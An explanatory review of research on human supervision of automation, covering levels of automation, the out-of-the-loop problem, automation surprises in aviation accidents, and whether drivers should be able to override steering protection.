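The evidence on automatic loading suggests that designers could leave some of the work to pilots, who have to read an altitude to type it in. But typing takes time, and programming the flight computer already adds to the workload during busy departures and arrivals. Olson also cites research by Hahn and Hansman suggesting that automation can free pilots to stay more aware of the whole route. Automatic loading may therefore make pilots less aware of their current altitude but more aware of their route, and a designer has to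 decide which matters more at that point in the flight.

### What people want from automation at home

Householders have less training than pilots and usually face less danger, but many also want to control their automation. In *Should it be automatic or manual*, Karjalainen (2013) interviewed 14 people in Finland about three home energy systems. For each system, participants chose among four designs, from the least automatic to fully automatic.

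| System | Least automatic | Second level | Third level | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Producing, storing and selling energy | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Reducing use when electricity is expensive | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

For room temperature, the popular third level was a thermostat that held whatever temperature the householder chose between 19 and 24°C. People wanted this control even if they seldom used it. One said, "We use thermostats only a couple of times a year at home". Karjalainen thinks it would be unwise for a heating system to keep interrupting people to ask whether they are comfortable, and better to let them start the interaction.

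For expensive electricity, the third level automatically stopped heavy appliances from running at peak prices but let the householder override it. Ten people chose this level, and none chose the version without an override. These householders were content for the machine to act first as long as they could override it, which is closer to management by exception than to the consent that pilots preferred. The two groups may have sensible reasons for wanting different arrangements, because an unwanted pause in heating the sauna is easy to notice and reverse, while a deleted altitude limit may be hard to notice and hard to reverse.

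Preferences were different for energy production, where 11 of the 14 chose the two least automatic designs. Several said they did not trust automation. One chose to program the system while admitting to being unable to operate it so, as in the cockpit, having the right to decide did not guarantee knowing how to use it. Karjalainen notes that a fully automatic system might well do better than non-expert householders.

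People were not consistently for or against automation. One interviewee with plumbing training chose fully automatic heating because they thought letting occupants adjust the temperature wastes energy, but wanted to program the energy production personally because they distrusted automation. Fourteen interviews give little indication of how common each view is in Finland, let alone elsewhere, but they do show that asking people whether they like automation in general would miss most of what they care about.

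### When the house overrules its owner

*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) reported an online experiment on how people responded to different levels of home automation. Participants controlled lights, blinds and appliances in a simulated smart home. One level was manual, and another only offered information or suggestions. At a third level, the home proposed an action and waited for the participant to click "Yes" or reject it. At the highest level, it acted without explicitly informing the participant, who could not stop it.

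In some scenarios, the home acted against what the participant had just done, for example by turning off a light the participant had turned on, to save energy. These conflicts reduced trust and acceptance more at higher levels of automation. The instructions had warned participants that the home might not carry out some of their commands, but this general warning was apparently not enough to make them accept being overruled.

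Asking works well in this setting because the proposal is easy to understand. A person who has just turned on a light knows what turning it off would do and can refuse at once. The pilots in the simulator could not judge proposals as easily. Halvachi and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for asking about simple actions whose effects people can see, but it provides little evidence about whether people can catch mistakes in complicated proposals.

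The highest level combined acting without permission, failing to inform the participant, and preventing the participant from stopping it, so the experiment also does not show whether people disliked acting first in particular. A home that turned off the light, explained why, and let the participant turn it back on might have done much better. The study collected 324 responses, but its breakdown of participants by age and sex covers only 128 people. If the analysis used those 128, spread evenly over the 16 combinations of conditions, each combination had only eight people. The 128 were also mostly young men who were comfortable with technology.

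### Do preferences last once people use the system?

People's stated preferences are a weak guide to what they will accept after using a system. Karjalainen's interviewees knew thermostats from daily life, but most had no experience of the other two systems, and Karjalainen warns that their attitudes could change with use. Many of their objections were practical, and a few months of use could remove or confirm some of them. For example, when asked about washing machines that start when electricity is cheap, they worried about noise at night, water damage while they were out, and wet clothes going mouldy.

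Experience can make people more accepting of automation. Halvachi and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study by Hartwich and others in which drivers' acceptance of automated driving rose significantly after they first tried it. But a first drive is short, and a simulator poses no physical danger. Experience can also make people less accepting, as it did when the simulated smart home kept turning off the lights.

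The airline pilots' preference deserves more weight than the householders' because the pilots already worked with automation and most had experienced its surprises. But they were comparing broad strategies in a questionnaire, so their answers do not show how they would feel about a particular system that had acted without asking and saved their aircraft. Field experience with automatic ground-collision avoidance is a better test of that, because the pilots are judging a system they have flown with.

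If a designer follows the survey and has the system ask first, pilots will probably like it initially. Whether they continue to like it may depend on how often it interrupts them and whether they discover that they have approved something they did not understand. To find out, researchers would have to record what the same operators want before they use a system and again after months of working with it. They would also have to count the bad proposals operators catch, because an arrangement could be popular for making operators feel in control while doing little to help them stop mistakes.

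## Can a person supervise a machine that acts first and reports afterwards?

A person can supervise such a machine if its mistakes do harm slowly enough for the person to find and undo them. But hours of watching a reliable machine make people worse at finding its mistakes.

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study approved bad clearances even though the system waited for their answer each time. Under act and report, the controller at the chemical plant learns about valve 12 only after the computer has closed it, and has to work out whether closing it was right while the rest of the plant is already responding. The controller may also have spent the previous six hours watching the computer get everything right.

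### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching a machine do a job are often slower or less accurate when they take over than people who were doing the job all along. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. It has several causes, some of which take effect faster than others.

Attention can slip within minutes, because watching for something that hardly ever happens is dull and tiring. Situation awareness suffers because the watcher has less reason to think. Controllers who decide to close a valve have to consider where the flow will go instead, and they will remember some of that reasoning later. They can skip it if the computer closes the valve and then tells them. Skill fades more slowly, over months or years without practice. Experiments that last an hour or two can measure the loss of attention and awareness but not the loss of skill, so they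 may understate the problem for people who have worked with a reliable machine for years.

An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) suggests that operators perform better when they keep even a small part in the action. In one condition, the computer located and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the task was fully automated. Both kinds of automation reduced errors in a tracking task compared with manual work, but pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the final decision. This supports having the machine ask first, regardless of the quality of the pilot's decision.

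### Complacency and missing information

Two controllers can miss the same valve that a computer wrongly closed, for different reasons. One never opens the log, because the computer has always been right. The other reads the log and checks the gauges but can't tell that anything is wrong, because no display shows that the valve also fed the cooling system. Only the first shows *complacency*, which means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants, usually because of too much trust. A better display would help the second controller but not the first, who isn't looking at it.

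Supervisors who lack information can easily seem complacent. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) cites a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults grow because they doubted themselves, not because they trusted the machine too much. They could see little of what the automation was doing, and they did not know how a manual correction would interfere with an automatic one already under way. The crew of the Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco had a similar problem.

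It is also hard to say how much checking is enough. Suppose checking one action takes 30 seconds. If the machine gets one action in ten wrong, the controller finds an error after five minutes of checking, on average. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, that takes more than eight hours. A controller with other work to do might reasonably check very little, and would look complacent only when an error occurred. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues note in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report RIL 2022-11) that complacency is a particular risk when people have several tasks at once.

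### Air traffic controllers as managers of exceptions

Management by exception is older than the computer. In 1911, the American engineer Frederick Taylor recommended that an assistant go through all the reports before they reached the manager and point out the unusually good and bad results. The manager could then see how the factory was doing in a few minutes. In automated systems, the computer does this screening instead of an assistant.

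In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to run air traffic this way. Under proposals known as "free flight", aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods wanted to know what that job would be like before anyone built the system. They gave four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot mock pages from future rulebooks and a static picture of a future radar screen. They then introduced an emergency and asked the group to solve it together under the new rules, with no hard time limit. Other sessions dealt with turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

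In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic are about to cross when one aircraft loses its radio. Its altitude reporting and collision-avoidance equipment may have failed too. The pilot had just reported starting to climb, so nobody knows the aircraft's height, and people disagree about whether it will land at the nearest suitable airport or carry on to its home base. The group considered several ways to step in.

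| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart | A sudden rush of work, and perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Make every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand | A flood of messages in the middle of an emergency |
| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody knows what those behind will do, and mixing the two kinds of control could bring aircraft together |
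| Warn the incoming pilots about the silent aircraft | Nobody can tell them where it is going |

The group never agreed on a plan. One controller finally asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their collision-avoidance displays. This was optimistic, because those displays depend on altitude replies that the faulty equipment may not have been sending.

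Controllers had to decide when to step in, how many aircraft to take over, and how much freedom to take from each, and the timing limited the other two choices. Early on, nobody knows which aircraft the problem will affect, so a controller has to restrict many of them, with little evidence to show the pilots and airlines who object. Later, the evidence is better, but there is only time to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft while the rest keep choosing their own routes in the same airspace. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that neither training nor experience can remove it.

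Experience may even mislead controllers, because those who step in early never find out whether the danger was real. After enough interventions that look needless, they may start to wait longer, until a close call makes them cautious again.

An alarm does not solve the problem either, because whoever sets its threshold faces the same choice between too early and too late. The system also switches from fully automatic to fully manual when the alarm sounds, so the controller may take over when the situation is already deteriorating. Dekker and Woods prefer a machine that shows its growing difficulty before it reaches its limit.

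They also distinguish between an *anomaly*, something going wrong in the process, and an *exception*, a judgement that whoever or whatever is handling the anomaly is not coping. At the chemical plant, a drop in pressure is an anomaly, and the computer closing the wrong valve in response is an exception. The message "Valve 12 closed" reads the same whether the computer has solved the problem or made it worse, so the operator still has to judge whether the computer is coping, and management by exception depends on that judgement.

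The study was small and exploratory. It had no comparison group working under ordinary air traffic control, so it cannot show how often managers of exceptions would fail. The participants were also supervising human pilots, most of whom they could call on the radio, and operators may not be able to talk to a plant computer in the same way. The lack of time pressure, if anything, makes the result more worrying, because experienced controllers who cannot agree on what to do with as much time as they like are unlikely to do better as the aircraft converge.

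### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tried to measure the trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They called their result the *lumberjack effect*, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), the effect is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because operators have lost situation awareness.

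"More automation" here means a higher *degree of automation*. A system has a higher degree if it does more within one of the four functions described earlier or also takes on a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by their results, counting two results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. With no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three systems make three pairs, so if two pairs agree and one disagrees, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. The averages across the experiments were:

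| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The improvement in routine performance is the firmest result. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and two of the 12 experiments strongly contradicted it. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Because the method uses ranks, the correlations measure how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. A correlation of −0.34 could mean that operators took a second or a minute longer to recover.

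The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the second figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

If there is a boundary at that point, all four arrangements for the leaking pipe are past it, because the computer chooses the valve even under ask first. The meta-analysis therefore gives a designer who worries about recovery a reason to leave the choice of action to the operator, but it provides little evidence about how much worse act and report is than ask first.

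### Do the results hold for trained operators?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and one of the other four used military personnel doing a task outside their expertise, according to *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018). Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning came to the subject through realistic simulator studies, including a series at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway listed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018). They argue that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours may not apply to a control room.

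In the four experiments without students, more automation improved routine performance among airline pilots, worsened it among the military personnel working outside their expertise, and did not change it in the other two groups. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested recovery after a failure, and it found no effect. This is too little evidence to contradict the lumberjack effect, but it also means the meta-analysis had hardly tested the effect on professionals, who matter most here.

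Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that ranked levels of automation describe real workplaces. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that gave their pilots a fixed set of levels and later dropped the levels. The pilots were combining the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that did not fit any single order.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which expert operators used a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse than the others and had better situation awareness on the researchers' measure.

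Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. Automation that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the test did not show what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what they were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
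- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off.
- With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real difference in recovery.
- The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The first criticism is the most damaging for act and report, where the worry is that the machine does the wrong thing and the operator fails to notice. A crew dealing with a broken valve while the computer works correctly is in a much better position. But Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they regard the question as open. Laboratory evidence therefore gives control-room designers reason to worry, but there is no good evidence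 yet on whether professional training removes the problem.

### When the machine fails to act

A later experiment comes closer to testing a machine that acts first and reports afterwards. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students play air traffic controllers in three half-hour scenarios. For half of the students, a computer highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths, and the students had to decide which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the computer resolved conflicts itself by instructing one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet, and it recorded this in a log on a second screen. Both computers dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

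Students whose computer acted on its own took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, though they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile minimum separation in the simulation. The other group, however, more often tried to separate aircraft that were not going to conflict.

All six failures were omissions, so a log of the computer's actions would not have shown the students the missed conflicts. A report after the act can help an operator find wrong actions, but to find missing ones the operator has to watch the traffic or the plant directly.

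The students trusted the computer that acted by itself much more, although the two computers were equally reliable. This may be because every action in its log was correct, while the other computer kept highlighting pairs that turned out to be harmless. If so, a log can make a machine seem more reliable than it is.

However, when a student's trust rose one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the next missed conflict. A one-point rise in workload made them 1.75 times less likely to resolve it, and a one-point rise in fatigue 1.4 times less likely. In the group whose computer acted by itself, trust made no significant difference. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had found that rising trust slowed recovery, but this one did not replicate that result. High workload and fatigue therefore look like better warning signs than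 low or high trust, at least in students over an afternoon.

### Experiments for the US nuclear regulator

Watkins and colleagues compared ask first with a veto window in a simulated nuclear control room. Forty-five students worked through an emergency procedure for a loss of power, each completing one scenario under each arrangement, while two researchers played the rest of the crew. At each of the 25 steps in a scenario, the student checked an instrument's state, watched a gauge for changes, or operated a control. The computer advised on every step, and the student could overrule it under either arrangement.

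| Measure | Ask first | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 8.76 seconds | 7.31 seconds |
| Time pressure (0–100) | 19 | 28 |
| Workload when checking instruments (1–5) | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| Workload when operating controls (1–5) | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Workload when watching a gauge (1–5) | 1.59 | 1.51 |

The veto window was faster but felt more hurried, and some measures of brain activity and heart rate also suggested a higher workload. Watkins and colleagues think that keeping track of the countdown may have added to the workload. Act and report has no countdown, so it might be less stressful, but only because the operator has lost the chance to stop the action. Trust did not differ significantly between the two arrangements and was moderate in both, even though the computer was right about 90% of the time.

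In each scenario, the computer gave the wrong answer for two of the 17 instrument checks. The researchers measured performance only by response time, so the results do not show whether students caught more of these errors when the computer asked first. That comparison would have been a better test of the operator's real control than any of the measures in the table.

A second experiment, with 31 students, used only the ask-first mode. The students also had to tap a label whenever one of 12 gauges fell below 20%. They noticed only about 60% of these changes, though they reported a very low workload. People can evidently miss a lot without being overloaded, which is a bad sign for anyone whose main job is to notice a machine's occasional mistakes.

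Using students is easier to defend for some of these results than for others. According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, earlier studies at the same facility found that simplified tasks placed comparable mental demands on students and experts, so students can help identify workload problems. But those studies did not cover automation, which was left for future research. A student who has used a computer for an hour may trust it and recover from its errors quite differently from an operator who has worked with it for ten years.

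### What the operator can still put right

The earlier comparison of asking first with acting first left out the possibility that the operator reverses a needless action. Let *k* be the chance that the operator notices the mistake and reverses it, and *h* the share of the loss that reversing it saves. As before, *p* is the chance that an alarm is true and *C* is the loss from a needless action. The expected loss under act and report is:

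(1 − *p*)·(1 − *k·h*)·*C*

For the leak detector, the earlier figures were about 4.6 for acting first and 2.7 for asking an operator who recognises every false alarm. If the operator reverses 80% of needless closures and each reversal saves three-quarters of the loss, the figure for acting and reporting is about 1.8, which makes it the better choice. If the operator reverses only 20%, the figure is about 3.9 and asking first is better. The two options are equal when *k·h* is about 0.41.

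The out-of-the-loop problem lowers *k*, and better displays and practice may raise it. The value of *h* depends mostly on the action. A pilot can extend speed brakes again if the computer retracts them needlessly, so *h* is high. After a needless missile launch, *h* may be zero, in which case even an alert operator who reads the report can't correct the mistake. In many cases *h* shrinks while the operator works out what happened, so a 12-second delay can matter even if the operator eventually finds every mistake.

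A report that arrives too late to limit the damage may still help the operator prevent the next mistake, by switching the system off or asking engineers to change its settings. This gives the operator considerable power over an action that the machine takes fifty times a day, but almost none over its response to an emergency that happens once in a career.

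## What should the machine say, and should the operator be able to override it?

A machine that acts first should announce the action as it starts and give a fuller explanation once the operator has time to read it. It is harder to decide whether the operator should be able to override the action, because an override prevents accidents when the machine has missed something but causes them when the operator has missed something.

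### Automation surprises

An *automation surprise* occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect. According to Inagaki, surprised operators tend to ask what the automation is doing now, why it did that, and what it is going to do next. A plant operator can see on the display that valve 12 is closing, but needs to know the computer's diagnosis to understand why, and its plan to know what the computer will do next.

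An Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in 1994 after its crew could not answer these questions in time. Inagaki describes a test flight to see how the autopilot handled an engine failure during a climb. The pilots switched it on six seconds after take-off, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet. The autopilot calculated a smooth level-off while both engines were running and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. Two seconds later, the crew reduced the left engine to idle, and they did not notice the autopilot change to the mode for levelling off.

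On one engine the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the climb rate it had already calculated. That mode did not limit how far the nose could rise. The pilots could tell that something was wrong but not what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover.

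### The 1985 Boeing 747 upset and Norman's argument

An engine failed on the Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco in 1985, and the autopilot hid the effects by correcting for them. The aircraft fell 31,500 feet and suffered severe damage. In Inagaki's account, the dive began when the captain disconnected the autopilot, but Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, writes that the autopilot reached the limit of what it could correct. In both accounts, the crew did not know how much correction was keeping the aircraft level.

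Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argues that the problem in such cases is poor feedback, not too much automation. He asks the reader to imagine that the captain hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is just as removed from the flying, but the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and the crew would start looking for the cause.

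He supports this with a pilot's report from 1987. A three-engined aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when the second officer mentioned that one fuel tank was emptying although the engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The aircraft was leaking fuel and about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating without alerting the crew. The second officer did not know what was wrong, but his remark made the others look.

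Norman's other main example involves no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer had said the approach was too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anything. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

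The Cape Cod crash shows that silence can be dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying. It also slightly weakens the thought experiment, because the captain was human and gave no more feedback than an autopilot.

Feedback has to attract attention when something changes, so putting more information on the display would not necessarily have helped these crews. The autopilots on both jets moved the pilots' own control wheels, so the evidence was already in front of them. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report. Norman suggests that an autopilot could alert the crew when it is correcting more than usual.

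Designers often leave such feedback out because the automation works without it. Programming an alert for one known problem is easy, but a general system would have to recognise anomalies nobody had listed and judge which were worth reporting. Norman thought this was beyond the technology of 1989. Simple alarms, each with its own threshold, are a poor substitute because they go off too often. Norman compares badly judged feedback to a nagging back-seat driver. He concludes that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so, because the automation of his day could take over the work without being able to discuss it.

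### Why level 6.5 exists

In a fast emergency, there may be no time to warn the operator before acting. A car at 80 km/h travels about 22 metres each second, so even a one-second countdown before braking could cause a crash. Braking first and reporting afterwards avoids the delay, but the driver feels the car brake before learning why.

Inagaki, Itoh and Moray added level 6.5, which is nearly as fast as level 7, to avoid this surprise.

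| When the message comes | Delay before the action | Surprise | Chance to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with time to veto (level 6) | The length of the countdown | Low, if the operator notices the message | The operator can prevent the action, if quick enough |
| As the action starts (level 6.5) | Almost none | Moderate, because the explanation arrives with the action | The operator can only limit or reverse the action, but can start at once |
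| Afterwards (level 7) | None | High, because the operator notices the effect first | The operator can only limit or reverse the action, and starts later |

Some evidence supports level 6.5's aim of avoiding surprise. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings with automatic safety actions in a driving simulator. Drivers accepted the machine taking control on its own initiative as long as it could not surprise them. This suggests that avoiding surprise is worth some effort, though a message at the moment of action is only one way to do it.

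Another way is for the human and the computer to exchange plans beforehand. Inagaki cites research by Greenstein and Revesman on two methods. If operators tell the computer what they intend to do, each side understands the other well, but telling it adds to their workload. If the computer predicts the operator's actions from a model, the operator has no extra work, but a wrong prediction can cause a new surprise.

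How often operators see a system work also affects how much explanation its messages need. Inagaki (2011) points out in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* that ordinary drivers see cruise control working every day but rarely see automatic emergency braking. Daily use can teach a driver what a brief dashboard symbol means. A message from an emergency system has to be clear the first time a driver sees it, unless the driver has learned about it in training.

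### What a useful report contains

"Valve 12 closed" is true, but the controller still has to find out most of what they need to know. A more useful report would cover five things, shown here with invented readings.

| Content | Example | What the controller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer sensed | Pressure down 8% at gauge 4, temperature up at sensor 6 | Check whether a sensor is broken |
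| What it did | Closed valve 12 | Confirm that the valve really moved |
| Why | Readings match a leak in line 12 | Judge whether another cause is more likely |
| What state the system is in now | Cooling water to reactor 2 is off, and line 12 is still under automatic control | Deal with the side effects |
| How to undo the action | Switch line 12 to manual, then open the valve | Reverse a mistake quickly |

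An operator can't read all this while a pipe is bursting, so the announcement could be as short as "Closing valve 12: leak", with the rest available a few seconds later. Inagaki's list of what an interface should convey includes the automation's intention, its reasons, its picture of the situation and the limits of its abilities. Knowing those limits would have helped the crew of the 747 most.

Instructions for undoing the action are easy to overlook. Before the crash at Nagoya, the pilot knew the autopilot was in go-around mode but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it, so knowing the system's state was not enough.

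Inagaki's example of adaptive cruise control shows why the machine's report to the operator should include what the machine has sensed. The system keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A third car cuts into the gap, and the driver assumes the system is now following the third car.

| The system is following | The driver thinks it is following | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original car | The car that cut in | The driver waits for the system to brake, but it has not detected the nearer car |
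| The car that cut in | The original car | The car slows when the driver does not expect it |
| No car, perhaps after a sharp bend | Either car | The driver relies on a system that has lost its target |

A light showing that cruise control is on would look the same in every row, but a display showing which car the system is tracking would reveal the mismatch before anyone had to brake. Inagaki recommends that designers list all such combinations and work backwards from each possible collision to its causes. Even when the driver and machine agree, the third car may cut in so closely that the system cannot slow down in time.

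An extra message can make things worse. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a car that wrongly infers that the driver is about to change lanes and blocks the steering. If the driver had no such plan and the car makes no sound, the driver may never notice the mistake. An alert would turn a harmless error into an annoying one. But if the designer leaves out the alert for this reason, a driver who does turn the wheel gets no alert when nothing happens. One solution would be to sound the alert only when the driver starts to steer.

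### Hard and soft protection

An operator can override *soft protection*, such as a stiffened steering wheel, but not *hard protection*, such as cancelled steering. The ten-step scale does not distinguish between them, since a machine at level 7 may or may not allow an override.

A stiff steering wheel also informs the driver, who feels at once which movement the car is resisting, without looking at a display or interpreting a sound.

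Because machines can make mistakes, hard protection can block an action that the operator has good reason to take. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (Inagaki, 2018), a Japanese article on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, gives an example. A car is approaching from behind in the next lane, so the machine blocks a lane change. Then a tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly in front. A driver who cannot stop in time might reasonably prefer to change lanes and risk hitting the approaching car.

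### Which kind prevents more crashes?

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) found that hard protection prevents more crashes when the machine is right about the danger. The finding comes from a simulator test with a vehicle hidden in the driver's blind spot.

Soft protection fails when drivers push through the resistance. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that soft protection could become less effective because drivers reasoned incorrectly under uncertainty. For example, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen, checks the mirror and sees nothing may conclude that the system is wrong. A message such as "Car in blind spot" might prevent that error, because it also explains why the mirror is empty.

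*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) also tested what happens when the machine does not detect the danger. Forty-eight people drove a simulator at 80 km/h and had to change lanes to pass slower cars. If a lane change was dangerous, the wheel became almost ten times harder to turn for half of them, but they could still force it. For the other half, the car disconnected the steering wheel and stayed in its lane. Both groups could still brake.

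Some hazards were in the blind spot, where both systems could detect them, and others were beyond the systems' abilities. In one scenario, a fast car came up from behind. In another, the system blocked a lane change because of a motorbike alongside, and then the car in front stopped so suddenly that braking alone could hardly prevent a crash. Each figure below is the number of crashes in 48 hazardous events.

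| Hazard | Type of crash | Driver could override | Driver could not override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's abilities | Side | 6 | 0 |
| Within the system's abilities | Rear-end | 1 | 3 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | Side | 23 | 20 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | Rear-end | 9 | 20 |

Letting drivers override a machine that was right led to the six side crashes in the top row, and stopping them from steering when the machine had missed something led to the 11 additional rear-end crashes in the bottom row. Hard protection results in fewer total crashes only if the system can handle more than two-thirds of hazards. That figure is rough because the counts are small and Alzamili chose the scenarios to expose the systems' weaknesses, but it illustrates why a designer needs to know how often the machine will meet a situation it cannot handle.

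Drivers braked sooner with the stiff wheel than with the disconnected one. They also turned the disconnected wheel further, which Alzamili takes as a sign that they understood the system less well. That inference is doubtful, because a stiff wheel is harder to turn whatever the driver understands. The system with the disconnected wheel sounded one tone just before it took over, another when the hazard had passed, and a third when it returned control. The tones indicated who had control but not what the hazard was.

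### Which kind do drivers prefer?

The experiments gave different results on whether drivers accept hard protection. In the 2007 experiment, drivers did not fully accept it. In Itoh and Inagaki's experiment, drivers found it as acceptable as soft protection or a warning. In Alzamili's experiment, drivers accepted hard protection more when the hazard was within the system's abilities, and soft protection more when it was not.

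One explanation is that drivers object less to losing control when they can see, at least afterwards, that there was a good reason for it. *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre* (Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka, 2024) provides some support. It tested a simulated car that drives itself under certain conditions but requires a person to be ready to take over. During emergency braking, the car cancelled the driver's attempt to steer. With another vehicle alongside, four of eight drivers were at least slightly satisfied with this. With the next lane empty, seven of ten were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. The groups were tiny, but the drivers' objections make sense, because steering into an empty lane might have been a good idea.

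### Weighing wrong overrides against wrong actions

Suppose, as before, that *p* is the chance that the machine is right to act, *L* is the loss if a correct action does not go ahead, and *C* is the loss from a wrong one. Let *u* be the chance that the operator overrides a correct action, and *v* the chance that the operator overrides a wrong one in time to prevent the loss. Allowing an override is better when:

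(1 − *p*)·*v·C* > *p·u·L*

Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and operators catch 60% of its wrong actions. Leaving a wrong action in place and overriding a correct one each cause a loss of 100. The override then prevents an average loss of 3 per action. If operators also override 10% of correct actions, it causes an average loss of 9.5, so hard protection is better. The override is worth having only if operators override less than about 3% of correct actions. If the machine is right only 80% of the time, that limit rises to 15%.

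A more reliable machine therefore makes an override harder to justify, unless its rare mistakes are much worse than the accidents it prevents. An override also has to work in practice. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the crews could not overcome the automatic system, so *v* was effectively zero.

Time pressure can reduce *v* without reducing *u*. Inagaki considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to judge that automatic emergency braking is wrong and intervene within a few seconds. But a driver can grab the steering wheel before judging whether to intervene. In *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)*, Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka (2023) found that many drivers intervened while a simulated car was steering around a hazard. Those who intervened when the sideways control force was particularly high tended to increase the risk.

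Training may reduce wrong overrides. Muslim and Itoh report Alzamili's experiment and two later ones in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*. In the last experiment, 42 drivers met four hazards on each of four days over a month. They crashed in 77 of 168 events without assistance, and in 26 with an assistance system after reading its manual. After practical training, they crashed in 8 events on the third day and none on the fourth. But the drivers met the same four types of hazard each day, and there was no untrained group that drove as many times, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what to expect.

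### Overrides that depend on the situation

A designer can use different kinds of protection in different cases. The system in Muslim and Itoh's training experiment stiffened the wheel when the driver could see the other vehicle, and disconnected the wheel only when that vehicle was in the blind spot. They had already compared this mixed system with the alternatives, using ten drivers per system and four hazards per driver.

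| System | Crashes in 40 events |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 27 |
| Always soft protection | 10 |
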